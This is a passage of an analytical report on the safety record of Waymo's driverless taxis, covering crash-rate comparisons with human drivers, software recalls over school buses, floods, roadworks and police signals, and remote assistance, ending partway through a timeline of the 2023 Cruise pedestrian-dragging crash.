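The judgment about what people would report is the weakest part of the method. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for police involvement in the reports and found it in 68% of the clearly reportable crashes, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of those they had rejected. They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But the rejected group is much larger than the others, so the percentages imply that the police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 that Teoh and colleagues counted. This doesn't prove an undercount, because officers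 may attend a driverless car's crash without filing a report. If Waymo's total were too low by the same proportion, the reduction would be about 64%.

The companies' written accounts of crashes also leave out details. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test of whether crashes were reportable to driverless-car crash reports from 2021 to 2026. Among crashes whose reports named a police agency in a separate field, the model judged 47% unreportable, nearly always because the written account didn't mention the police.

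Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, or 4% according to IIHS's public summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had 2 crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

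### Why the two figures differ

IIHS's figure of 68% is lower than Waymo's 82% mainly because it covers every crash a person would probably report, including those that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%. An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles showed a similar pattern, with 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes.

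Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes and Waymo found 82%, but their underlying rates differ greatly. Teoh and colleagues compared 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo with 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo compares 0.67 with 3.77. Waymo counts any alleged injury, whereas Teoh and colleagues often left out a crash if someone complained of pain but left the scene, since the police would probably not have heard of it. They also separated out seven Waymo crashes in which it was unknown whether anyone was hurt. If people were hurt in all seven, the reduction they found would fall to about 72%.

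The human rates also differ. The table compares the IIHS rates, before and after dividing by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes, with the benchmarks on Waymo's page.

| City | IIHS human injury rate, per million miles | Corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

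For Phoenix and Los Angeles, the corrected IIHS rates are almost the same as Waymo's benchmarks, even though the years and exact areas differ. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high, probably mainly because of geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's taxis drove mostly in San Francisco itself during those years, and Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the districts where they drive most. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so the 35% reduction IIHS found for San Francisco probably understates how much better Waymo did there.

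Still, 3.6 is a large factor to attribute to geography, and San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts across all its cities. If the benchmark used the IIHS-based rate of 1.87 for San Francisco, it would predict about 620 injury crashes in total rather than about 1,020, and Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82% to 71%. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends heavily on the adjustment for San Francisco, but it remains large with either rate.

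### Which crashes the cars avoid

Kusano and colleagues sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data on the Waymo page show the same pattern. The taxis have had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. They have also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93, and 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with a predicted 72.

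Intersections and pedestrians are a good test of driving in an open environment, because the car has to respond to people whose behaviour it can't know in advance. Waymo's low crash numbers at intersections and with pedestrians are therefore better evidence of driving skill than a low overall crash rate would be. However, a taxi that plans its route to avoid awkward turns would also have fewer intersection crashes.

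Among the common types of crash, Waymo improves least on human drivers in rear-end crashes. It reports 88 with injuries, against a predicted 169, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the taxi. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. These percentages are based on 2 and 13 Waymo crashes, respectively, and the 40% difference could be due to chance.

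Jang found the same imbalance in the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several companies. The driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. Among human drivers the numbers are equal, because every such crash has one vehicle in each role.

The evidence is against abrupt braking as the main explanation for this imbalance, although it could produce one by causing rear-end crashes that are never blamed on the car's software. Waymo's cars don't seem to get hit from behind more often than human drivers do. Jang also found that driverless cars were stopped in 52% of the rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers, so they aren't unusually likely to be hit while stopped.

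### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's crash record covers only the roads and conditions the company has chosen, and none of its five cities gets much snow. Waymo replies that both sides of the comparison exclude snow, and that human drivers in the same districts face much the same conditions as its taxis. That is true of street layout and local traffic. But people may keep driving through a storm when a company suspends its service, and the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't match human and taxi miles by weather or time of day.

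This bias could work for or against Waymo. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If the taxis do more of their driving at night, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo. But 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, so its cars may have driven more on slow streets, where crashes tend to do less harm. Determining the direction of the bias would require mileage broken down by lighting and speed limit.

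Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car on the road. To test whether this explains the result, researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims against human drivers. According to Jang's paper on insurance pricing, Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. Its rate of property-damage claims was 88% lower than that of human drivers generally and 86% lower than that of people driving recent models. For injury claims, its rate was 92% and 90% lower, respectively. Newer cars therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference, though two injury claims are too few to estimate the injury rate precisely.

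Empty taxis have a larger effect, though only on how much harm a crash does and not on how often crashes happen. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 31 involved a car with nobody in it, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang measured the effect in more serious crashes across the driverless companies. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap.

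Waymo answers that its injury count includes people outside the taxi, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag deployments in any vehicle are 82% lower, the same reduction as for injuries. This is a strong reply because it shows that the taxis have far fewer hard collisions as well as fewer people to injure.

The law requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so all these rates, including IIHS's, use mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. A modest error in the mileage would change little. An 82% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 48 million of the 271 million miles it reports. The more serious problem is that other companies publish too little mileage for anyone to calculate comparable rates. The evidence applies to Waymo's cars, with the remote staff who advise them, and can't be extended to driverless cars in general. The rates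 also exclude failures without a crash, such as those behind Waymo's recalls over school buses and flooded roads.

Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a fleet could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo replies that its taxis share the road with these people, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Both points are fair if the question is whether the taxis make the roads safer, but they don't address how well the software drives compared with a competent person. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate and add that a rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

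Professional drivers might be a better standard, but the data are poor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator. The human crash rate was also uncertain, because two research institutes had estimated higher rates for ride-hail drivers than the study found for Uber drivers. Waymo says public data still don't allow such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

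### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024, but this is weak evidence that the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate in their data, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles, so it would have a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

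By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than these drivers. That is less than the 273 million needed at the national death rate, partly because the IIHS rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Waymo has now driven about twice the 136 million miles required, and at these drivers' rate it would have had about six fatal crashes. One or none would be reasonable evidence that Waymo is safer, but two or three could still be luck.

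Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would prevent many of the deaths that people cause. They can't show whether it would cause other kinds of deaths, because the simulations included only crashes that human drivers had had.

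### The Santa Monica crash

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing injuries that Teoh and colleagues describe as minor. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had opened an investigation by April. Teoh and colleagues cite no findings from it in their July paper.

The crash is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's record, compared with 93 expected under the benchmark. That comparison doesn't show whether the car drove well on this occasion. Analysts can judge a single crash by asking what an attentive human would have done in the same situation. Waymo uses a similar standard in its own safety tests, based on a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and already looking at the danger.

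A hypothetical example shows how to compare the software with an attentive human driver. Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 25 mph and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who takes 0.8 seconds to react covers almost 9 metres before braking and hits the child at about 23 mph. Software that reacts in 0.2 seconds has nearly 8 metres left to brake and hits the child at about 9 mph.

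But a careful driver might have slowed to 15 mph on seeing a school and parked cars that could hide a child. That driver would stop in about 8.6 metres and not hit the child, even with the slower reaction. The result of the comparison therefore depends on whether the hypothetical driver starts at the car's actual speed or at the speed a careful person would have chosen. Starting at the car's speed tests only how it reacts to a danger it can already see. Driving well also includes slowing down in advance, which matters more in an open environment, where a car can't know what will appear from behind a parked van.

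## Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods, roadworks and police hand signals

Crash rates leave out most of the driving mistakes that led Waymo to recall its software. Between September 2025 and November 2026, its taxis passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes. One taxi also moved off while a police officer still wanted it to wait. Waymo has reported a collision only in the case involving the police officer.

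In the United States, a recall begins when a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect, and the cars don't always have to go to a workshop. Waymo owns all the affected taxis and updates their software itself. It had finished updating the fleet before it filed the recalls over school buses and hand signals. Since the taxis share their software, a recall can cover thousands of cars even if only a few made the error. The filings are the best public record of what went wrong, but Waymo wrote the explanations in them.

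### School buses

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign on a folding arm, other drivers have to wait until the signals go off, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo taxi that didn't wait, according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes the manoeuvre. The taxi came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near students getting off, and turned left around it, passing the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

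Waymo explained the fault behind a series of such violations in its December recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has a feature that keeps taxis from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users would do next. With this version, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way while the bus's signals were still active.

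These taxis recognised the bus and began to obey the rule, but a few seconds later a second rule, against blocking buses, overrode it. Both rules are sensible, but a human driver would know that the second doesn't apply while children are getting off. The second rule was in the software before August but didn't cause this behaviour until Waymo changed another part of the software, so tests of the older version around school buses would not have revealed the problem. This illustrates Jang's point about insurance, that a new release can change the risk abruptly.

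The first event Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected cars, which gave waiting for a school bus priority over getting out of its way. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last for an event on 14 November, and of no collisions.

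Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations by then or shortly afterwards. Five came after Waymo said it had issued software updates, according to The Robot Report. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a taxi that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the taxi, "while the student was still in the road". The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times buses pick up and drop off students. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and said its recent fixes were sufficient.

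The violations continued in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them in detail. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a road with two lanes in each direction. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The taxi then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise its cars from elsewhere. After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

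This violation had a different cause from the fault Waymo described in December. In the autumn, taxis stopped for school buses but then gave another rule priority. In January, the software apparently couldn't determine whether the signals were active, and the person it queried gave the wrong answer. Fixing one cause of a violation can leave others in place.

NHTSA is now examining whether the fix was adequate. It announced the inquiry, which covers 2,895 vehicles, on 9 November 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report cites the 19 violations in Austin and six recorded by public schools in Atlanta. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to the report. The Austin district had listed all 19 of its cases in a letter in November 2025, so they can't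 account for that majority, and NHTSA must be counting later incidents as well.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is some evidence of progress, particularly in Austin, where the bus in the January case carried cameras that film passing vehicles. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and follows up, and the period since March includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

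The number of stopped buses the taxis encountered also matters. If they encountered 10,000 after March without a violation, the rule of three would put the true violation rate below 0.03%, but with only 300 encounters the rate could be as high as 1%. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but no figure has appeared in the filings or in press reports of the new inquiry.

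### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the taxi slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt.

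Unlike the taxi that needed help with the school bus, this one had recognised the hazard, but it acted wrongly on an uncertain judgment. Slowing down is right for a large puddle, but in deep water a car can lose its grip or float, and a sensor that detects only the surface can't easily distinguish a puddle from deep water.

Stopping at every doubtful patch of water would have its own drawbacks. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 wet patches on fast roads during a storm, and two are too deep to cross. If the software wrongly doubts 5% of the harmless ones, a rule to stop whenever in doubt would cause about 50 unnecessary stops to avoid two floods. That may well be worth it, since a flood can kill and a stop usually just causes a delay. But some of those stops would be in front of fast traffic in heavy rain, so engineers also have to account for the danger of stopping.

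On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD), using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This didn't yet change how the cars respond to water, and the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles, listed it as an interim remedy. In early May, Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. The regulator replied under the heading "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report.

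The April restriction doesn't seem to have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because taxis were entering flooded streets. Some of these may have been slower streets, which the restriction wasn't meant to cover. The pause still shows how hard it is to keep cars out of floods using only forecasts and maps, because water can collect on a street within minutes.

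### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had trouble with road closures before the company carried passengers on freeways. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes how, one night in April, a taxi returning to its depot pulled over in an area blocked off by cones. Five more Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it into the closed road. The first taxi couldn't take another route because the only alternative was the freeway, which its ODD at the time excluded unless a person was at the wheel.

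Waymo began driverless freeway trips for passengers in November 2025. The following spring, its taxis entered closed construction zones 13 times. One taxi on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that in the May incidents the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

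The second reason resembles the school-bus fault, because a rule sensible by itself overrode a more important one. Swerving away from a truck is usually good driving, but not if it takes the car through a row of cones towards workers. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one such ride in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up". Police chased it until it left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

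Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events and lifted the restriction after introducing measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. After the May events it restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. This time it also began installing a software update, on 16 June, meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its procedures for finding out about planned roadworks and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a closure. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. On 30 July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the taxis would be back on Bay Area freeways within days.

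Waymo's cars started entering closed lanes again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the November filings, counts eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out that the last three happened three days after Waymo had narrowed the ODD, the conditions in which its cars may drive, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Waymo attributed the autumn entries to "unusual circumstances" but has not said publicly how they differed from the spring ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the June update failed in situations it was designed for or whether the cars had met new kinds of closure.

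Roadworks show why it is hard to know whether an update has fixed a problem. Infobae notes that the cars rely partly on detailed maps made in advance, which can become out of date when the road suddenly changes. The cars then have to work out what displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures mean. Familiar objects may be arranged differently at each closure, so an update that handles past closures may not handle the next one.

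On 6 November a Waymo taxi also tried to get past a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while somebody clears debris ahead. Hogan was confused the first time he saw one, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he assumed that an officer swerving with lights flashing didn't want to be overtaken. A driver who has never seen the procedure can get it right by thinking about what the police probably want. The taxi's behaviour is evidence that the software was worse at this kind of inference, at least on that occasion.

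California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited the traffic break and an incident on 5 November in which three taxis entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and, according to CBS News, stressed that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective measures. The ban has no end date. Before it is lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

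Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. In late November the suspension was still in force and Waymo was still working on a fix. Its taxis ran as normal on ordinary streets, and it was testing cars on freeways with its specialists behind the wheel.

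Waymo emphasises that none of the autumn entries involved a collision or an injury. But 11 entries are far too few to show that such mistakes are harmless. That record is consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry (at 95% confidence).

Even this assumes that the entries were independent, and they were not. The taxis share software, so if one wrongly enters past a row of cones, the next may well do the same. Of the 24 entries in spring and autumn, 18 seem to have happened on four days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November.

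### A police officer's hand signal

The other November recall concerned a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filing, an officer signalled a Waymo taxi to stop, and it did. While it waited, crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer. Once the way ahead looked clear, the taxi moved off, although the officer hadn't signalled it to go, and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

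Waymo concluded that its software did not reliably retain an instruction from a person directing traffic when that person was temporarily out of sight. The taxi had interpreted the officer's gesture correctly, so better gesture recognition would not have prevented the crash.

A red light stays on for as long as drivers must stop, so a driver can mostly obey by reacting to what the light shows at that moment. But a police officer may raise a hand for two seconds and expect a driver to wait for a minute. The software therefore has to store the order and keep following it until something cancels it.

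It is hard to specify what cancels an officer's order to stop. A wave from the same officer clearly does, and a passing lorry clearly doesn't. It is less clear when the officer hands over to a colleague, turns to deal with another lane, or gets into a car and leaves after the traffic lights come back on. If the software drops the order too soon, it repeats the May crash. If it never drops the order, the taxi stays at the junction after the police have gone, which may be safe for its passengers but blocks the traffic behind. The school-bus rule is simpler in this respect because the flashing lights and extended arm normally stay in view until the rule stops applying.

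Waymo began to install a fix in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. This recall also covered 4,488 vehicles. Tiền Phong reports that the May crash was the only collision Waymo had linked to the fault. This suggests that the fault rarely causes harm, so a few months without another crash would be weak evidence that the fix works. A better test would be to run the updated software through many staged or simulated junctions with different officers, obstructions and handovers.

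### Restrictions and repairs

Waymo responded to these failures by restricting where and when its cars could drive, which narrows the ODD, and by changing the software so that they would drive better in the same conditions. A recall may include either or both, and news reports often call either one a fix.

| Failure | Restriction on driving | Change to the software | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
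| School buses, autumn 2025 | None; Waymo refused to stop at school-bus times | Update finished on 17 November 2025 | More violations; NHTSA inquiry in November 2026 |
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Weather controls and map changes on the same day | Still in development when Waymo filed the recall | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | Freeway driving restricted in April and again in May | Update finished on 29 June | 11 more entries in October and November |
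| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | ODD narrowed on 6 November; later, all driverless freeway trips suspended | In development in late November | Three more entries on 9 November, before the full suspension |
| Hand signals, May 2026 | None reported | Update finished on 6 November | Too early to judge |

Restrictions can be introduced faster than software updates. Waymo put the flood restriction in place within a day, whereas the school-bus update reached the last cars eight weeks after the first known event. It makes sense to keep cars out of the situation that triggers a dangerous fault while engineers look for the cause. Waymo refused to do this around Austin's schools, which is harder to defend in hindsight because its taxis kept passing school buses after the update.

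However, a restriction works only if the company knows in advance where the danger will be. A rule to stay off all freeways is easy to enforce because they are on the map, but a rule to avoid closed freeway lanes is much harder because somebody has to know which lanes are closed. Planned roadworks appear in schedules, but crews may start early or move the cones, and emergency closures aren't scheduled. Without this information, the car has to recognise the closure itself, which the cars had failed to do. That may be why the narrower ODD of 6 November didn't prevent the entries three days later, and why a complete suspension was the next step.

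Restrictions also make the service less useful. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing the freeways could change the taxis' routes, the length of rides and their cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it would not show any of these effects.

The best time to judge robustness is when a company lifts a restriction. If the cars can then handle a situation they used to fail in, they have probably improved. Waymo lifted restrictions on its freeway service in the summer of 2026, but its cars entered construction zones again that autumn, which shows that they hadn't improved enough. The June update may still have made them better at recognising these zones, and they might have entered more of them without it. Checking this would require data on how many closures the cars encountered before and after the update.

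Even if Waymo's measures had succeeded, the result would have been hard to interpret because the company introduced several together. Better information about planned roadworks reduces the number of closures a car meets, and extra help from remote staff makes up for some of its mistakes. Both are worthwhile, but with them in place, a fall in the number of cars entering closures wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from the driving software.

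### Rare events in a large fleet

Some of the situations in these recalls are very unusual for any one driver. Many people will never meet a traffic break or a junction where a lorry hides the officer who has just told them to stop. A large fleet meets such things all the time. Waymo's taxis drove 50.7 million miles between April and June 2026, which is about 4 million a week. Waymo's own comparison of its mileage with human driving lifetimes implies roughly 0.9 million miles per lifetime. If an event happens to a human driver once in a lifetime on average, and the taxis meet it at the same rate per mile, the fleet will meet it

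$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{900{,}000} \approx 4.4$$

times a week, or about 230 times a year. A week with no such event would be unusual, with a probability of $e^{-4.4}$, or about 1%. And this is for a single kind of event. If the long tail contains a hundred kinds that are equally rare, the fleet meets one or another of them more than 60 times a day.

This calculation implies that Waymo's taxis will regularly fail in strange ways even if they handle almost every strange situation well. A fleet that got 99% of those 230 yearly events right would still fail about twice a year at each kind, and passers-by would film some of the failures. Embarrassing videos could therefore keep appearing even if the taxis drove very well, so the videos can't by themselves show that the taxis are worse than people.

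The other consequence, less favourable to Waymo, is that a developer can't dismiss a situation as too rare to matter if its fleet will meet it this week. An individual driver may never need to know what a traffic break is, but a company with thousands of cars on the road has to prepare for one. Scale also helps, because one taxi's mistake can lead to an update for all of them, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. But updates can spread faults too, and a single release introduced the school-bus fault to about 3,000 cars.

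Rarity explains the failures with school buses much less than those with traffic breaks. School buses stop on American roads every school day, and every American driver has to learn the rule about stopping for them. The size of Waymo's fleet helps to explain why so many violations came to light. Roadworks are also fairly common, though each is laid out differently.

### Whether people make the same mistakes less often

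Nobody seems to have published a rate of human error that can be compared with Waymo's in any of these cases. The closest evidence is on school buses. According to Waymo's filing, its safety board looked at "rates of human drivers improperly passing school buses" before deciding on the recall, but the filing includes no figures. The NTSB reported that five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident, which suggests that the human rate can be high. But a single stop in Austin can't establish a rate, and there is no count of the drivers who waited.

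For closed freeway lanes, we can at least estimate the taxis' rate. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 23 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. It entered closed lanes 11 times, or once per 2.1 million miles, which is roughly once every 2.3 human driving lifetimes. But most of those miles were probably on ordinary streets. If a tenth were on freeways, the taxis entered a closed lane about once every 210,000 freeway miles. At that rate, a person who drove 300,000 freeway miles in a lifetime would do it once or twice. Many drivers would probably say they have never driven through cones into active roadworks. If they are right, the taxis are worse than people at this task. But the share of freeway miles is a guess, drivers may not remember or admit their mistakes, and some people do follow other cars into closures, as in the San Francisco ramp incident.

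Hogan objects to relying on such comparisons for a different reason. He doubts that the taxi at the traffic break would have hit anything, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions, but he thinks even a small chance of a runaway taxi is unacceptable to regulators. Regulators have good reason to be stricter with a fleet than with individual drivers. Police and road workers need to know that a closure will hold. If an impatient driver ignores one, the police can stop that driver, and the next driver may behave differently. If the software has a fault, other taxis will behave the same way at the next closure, and officers there may have no way to correct it on the spot.

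The human rate would be most practical to measure for school buses, because cameras on the stop arms record human drivers and driverless taxis at the same stops. A researcher could count how many vehicles of each kind arrived while the signals were on and how many waited. These counts would also show whether Waymo's updates had made a difference, without relying on citations.

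## Human helpers behind driverless cars: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco power cut of 2025

The Waymo taxi that illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 had first sent a request for advice to a person in Michigan. Every major company that runs driverless cars in the United States employs remote assistance staff to deal with situations that are ambiguous to the software, so a service's ability to cope with the unexpected depends partly on these staff. In October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged an injured pedestrian before its remote staff could intervene. In December 2025, Waymo taxis sent so many requests for help during a power cut in San Francisco that the staff fell behind.

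### From a car's question to its next move

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, answered that its staff can only give information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure. The lorry acts on the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so.

Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar process. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes even if the software could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available human agent with the right training, who may confirm what the software has identified or suggest a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions. When the advice arrives, the software checks it against current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. Waymo says the process usually takes seconds, and that in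 the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before the agent answers. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checks on whether the cabin is clean.

Waymo's remote agents can't steer a car through traffic. They have a tool for moving a stranded car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

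If nobody answers, Aurora's lorry should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, another developer of driverless taxis, leaves the car stopped and may send someone to it. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Waymo doesn't explain in its letter what a car does if the connection works but all the agents are busy, as happened in San Francisco.

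The car can reject some mistaken human advice, such as a path that would take it into a cyclist its sensors have detected. But the taxi in Austin apparently couldn't read the bus's signals itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

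Markey's staff also worry about transmission delays, particularly for Waymo's agents in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds from the Philippines and 150 from the US. That 100-millisecond difference could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but much less to someone who needs several seconds to answer a question. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the bus was in the US.

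### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After the crash, it hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to write a technical report and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the reports with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined them into a single timeline.

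Neither report is fully independent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and the public version of Exponent's report has redactions. But the technical findings are unfavourable to the company that paid for them, which makes them more credible.

At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. While she was in the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted she would be out of the lane before it got there. The table gives times in seconds before or after the taxi hit her.

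| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it doesn't consider that possibility |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
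| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to stop the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

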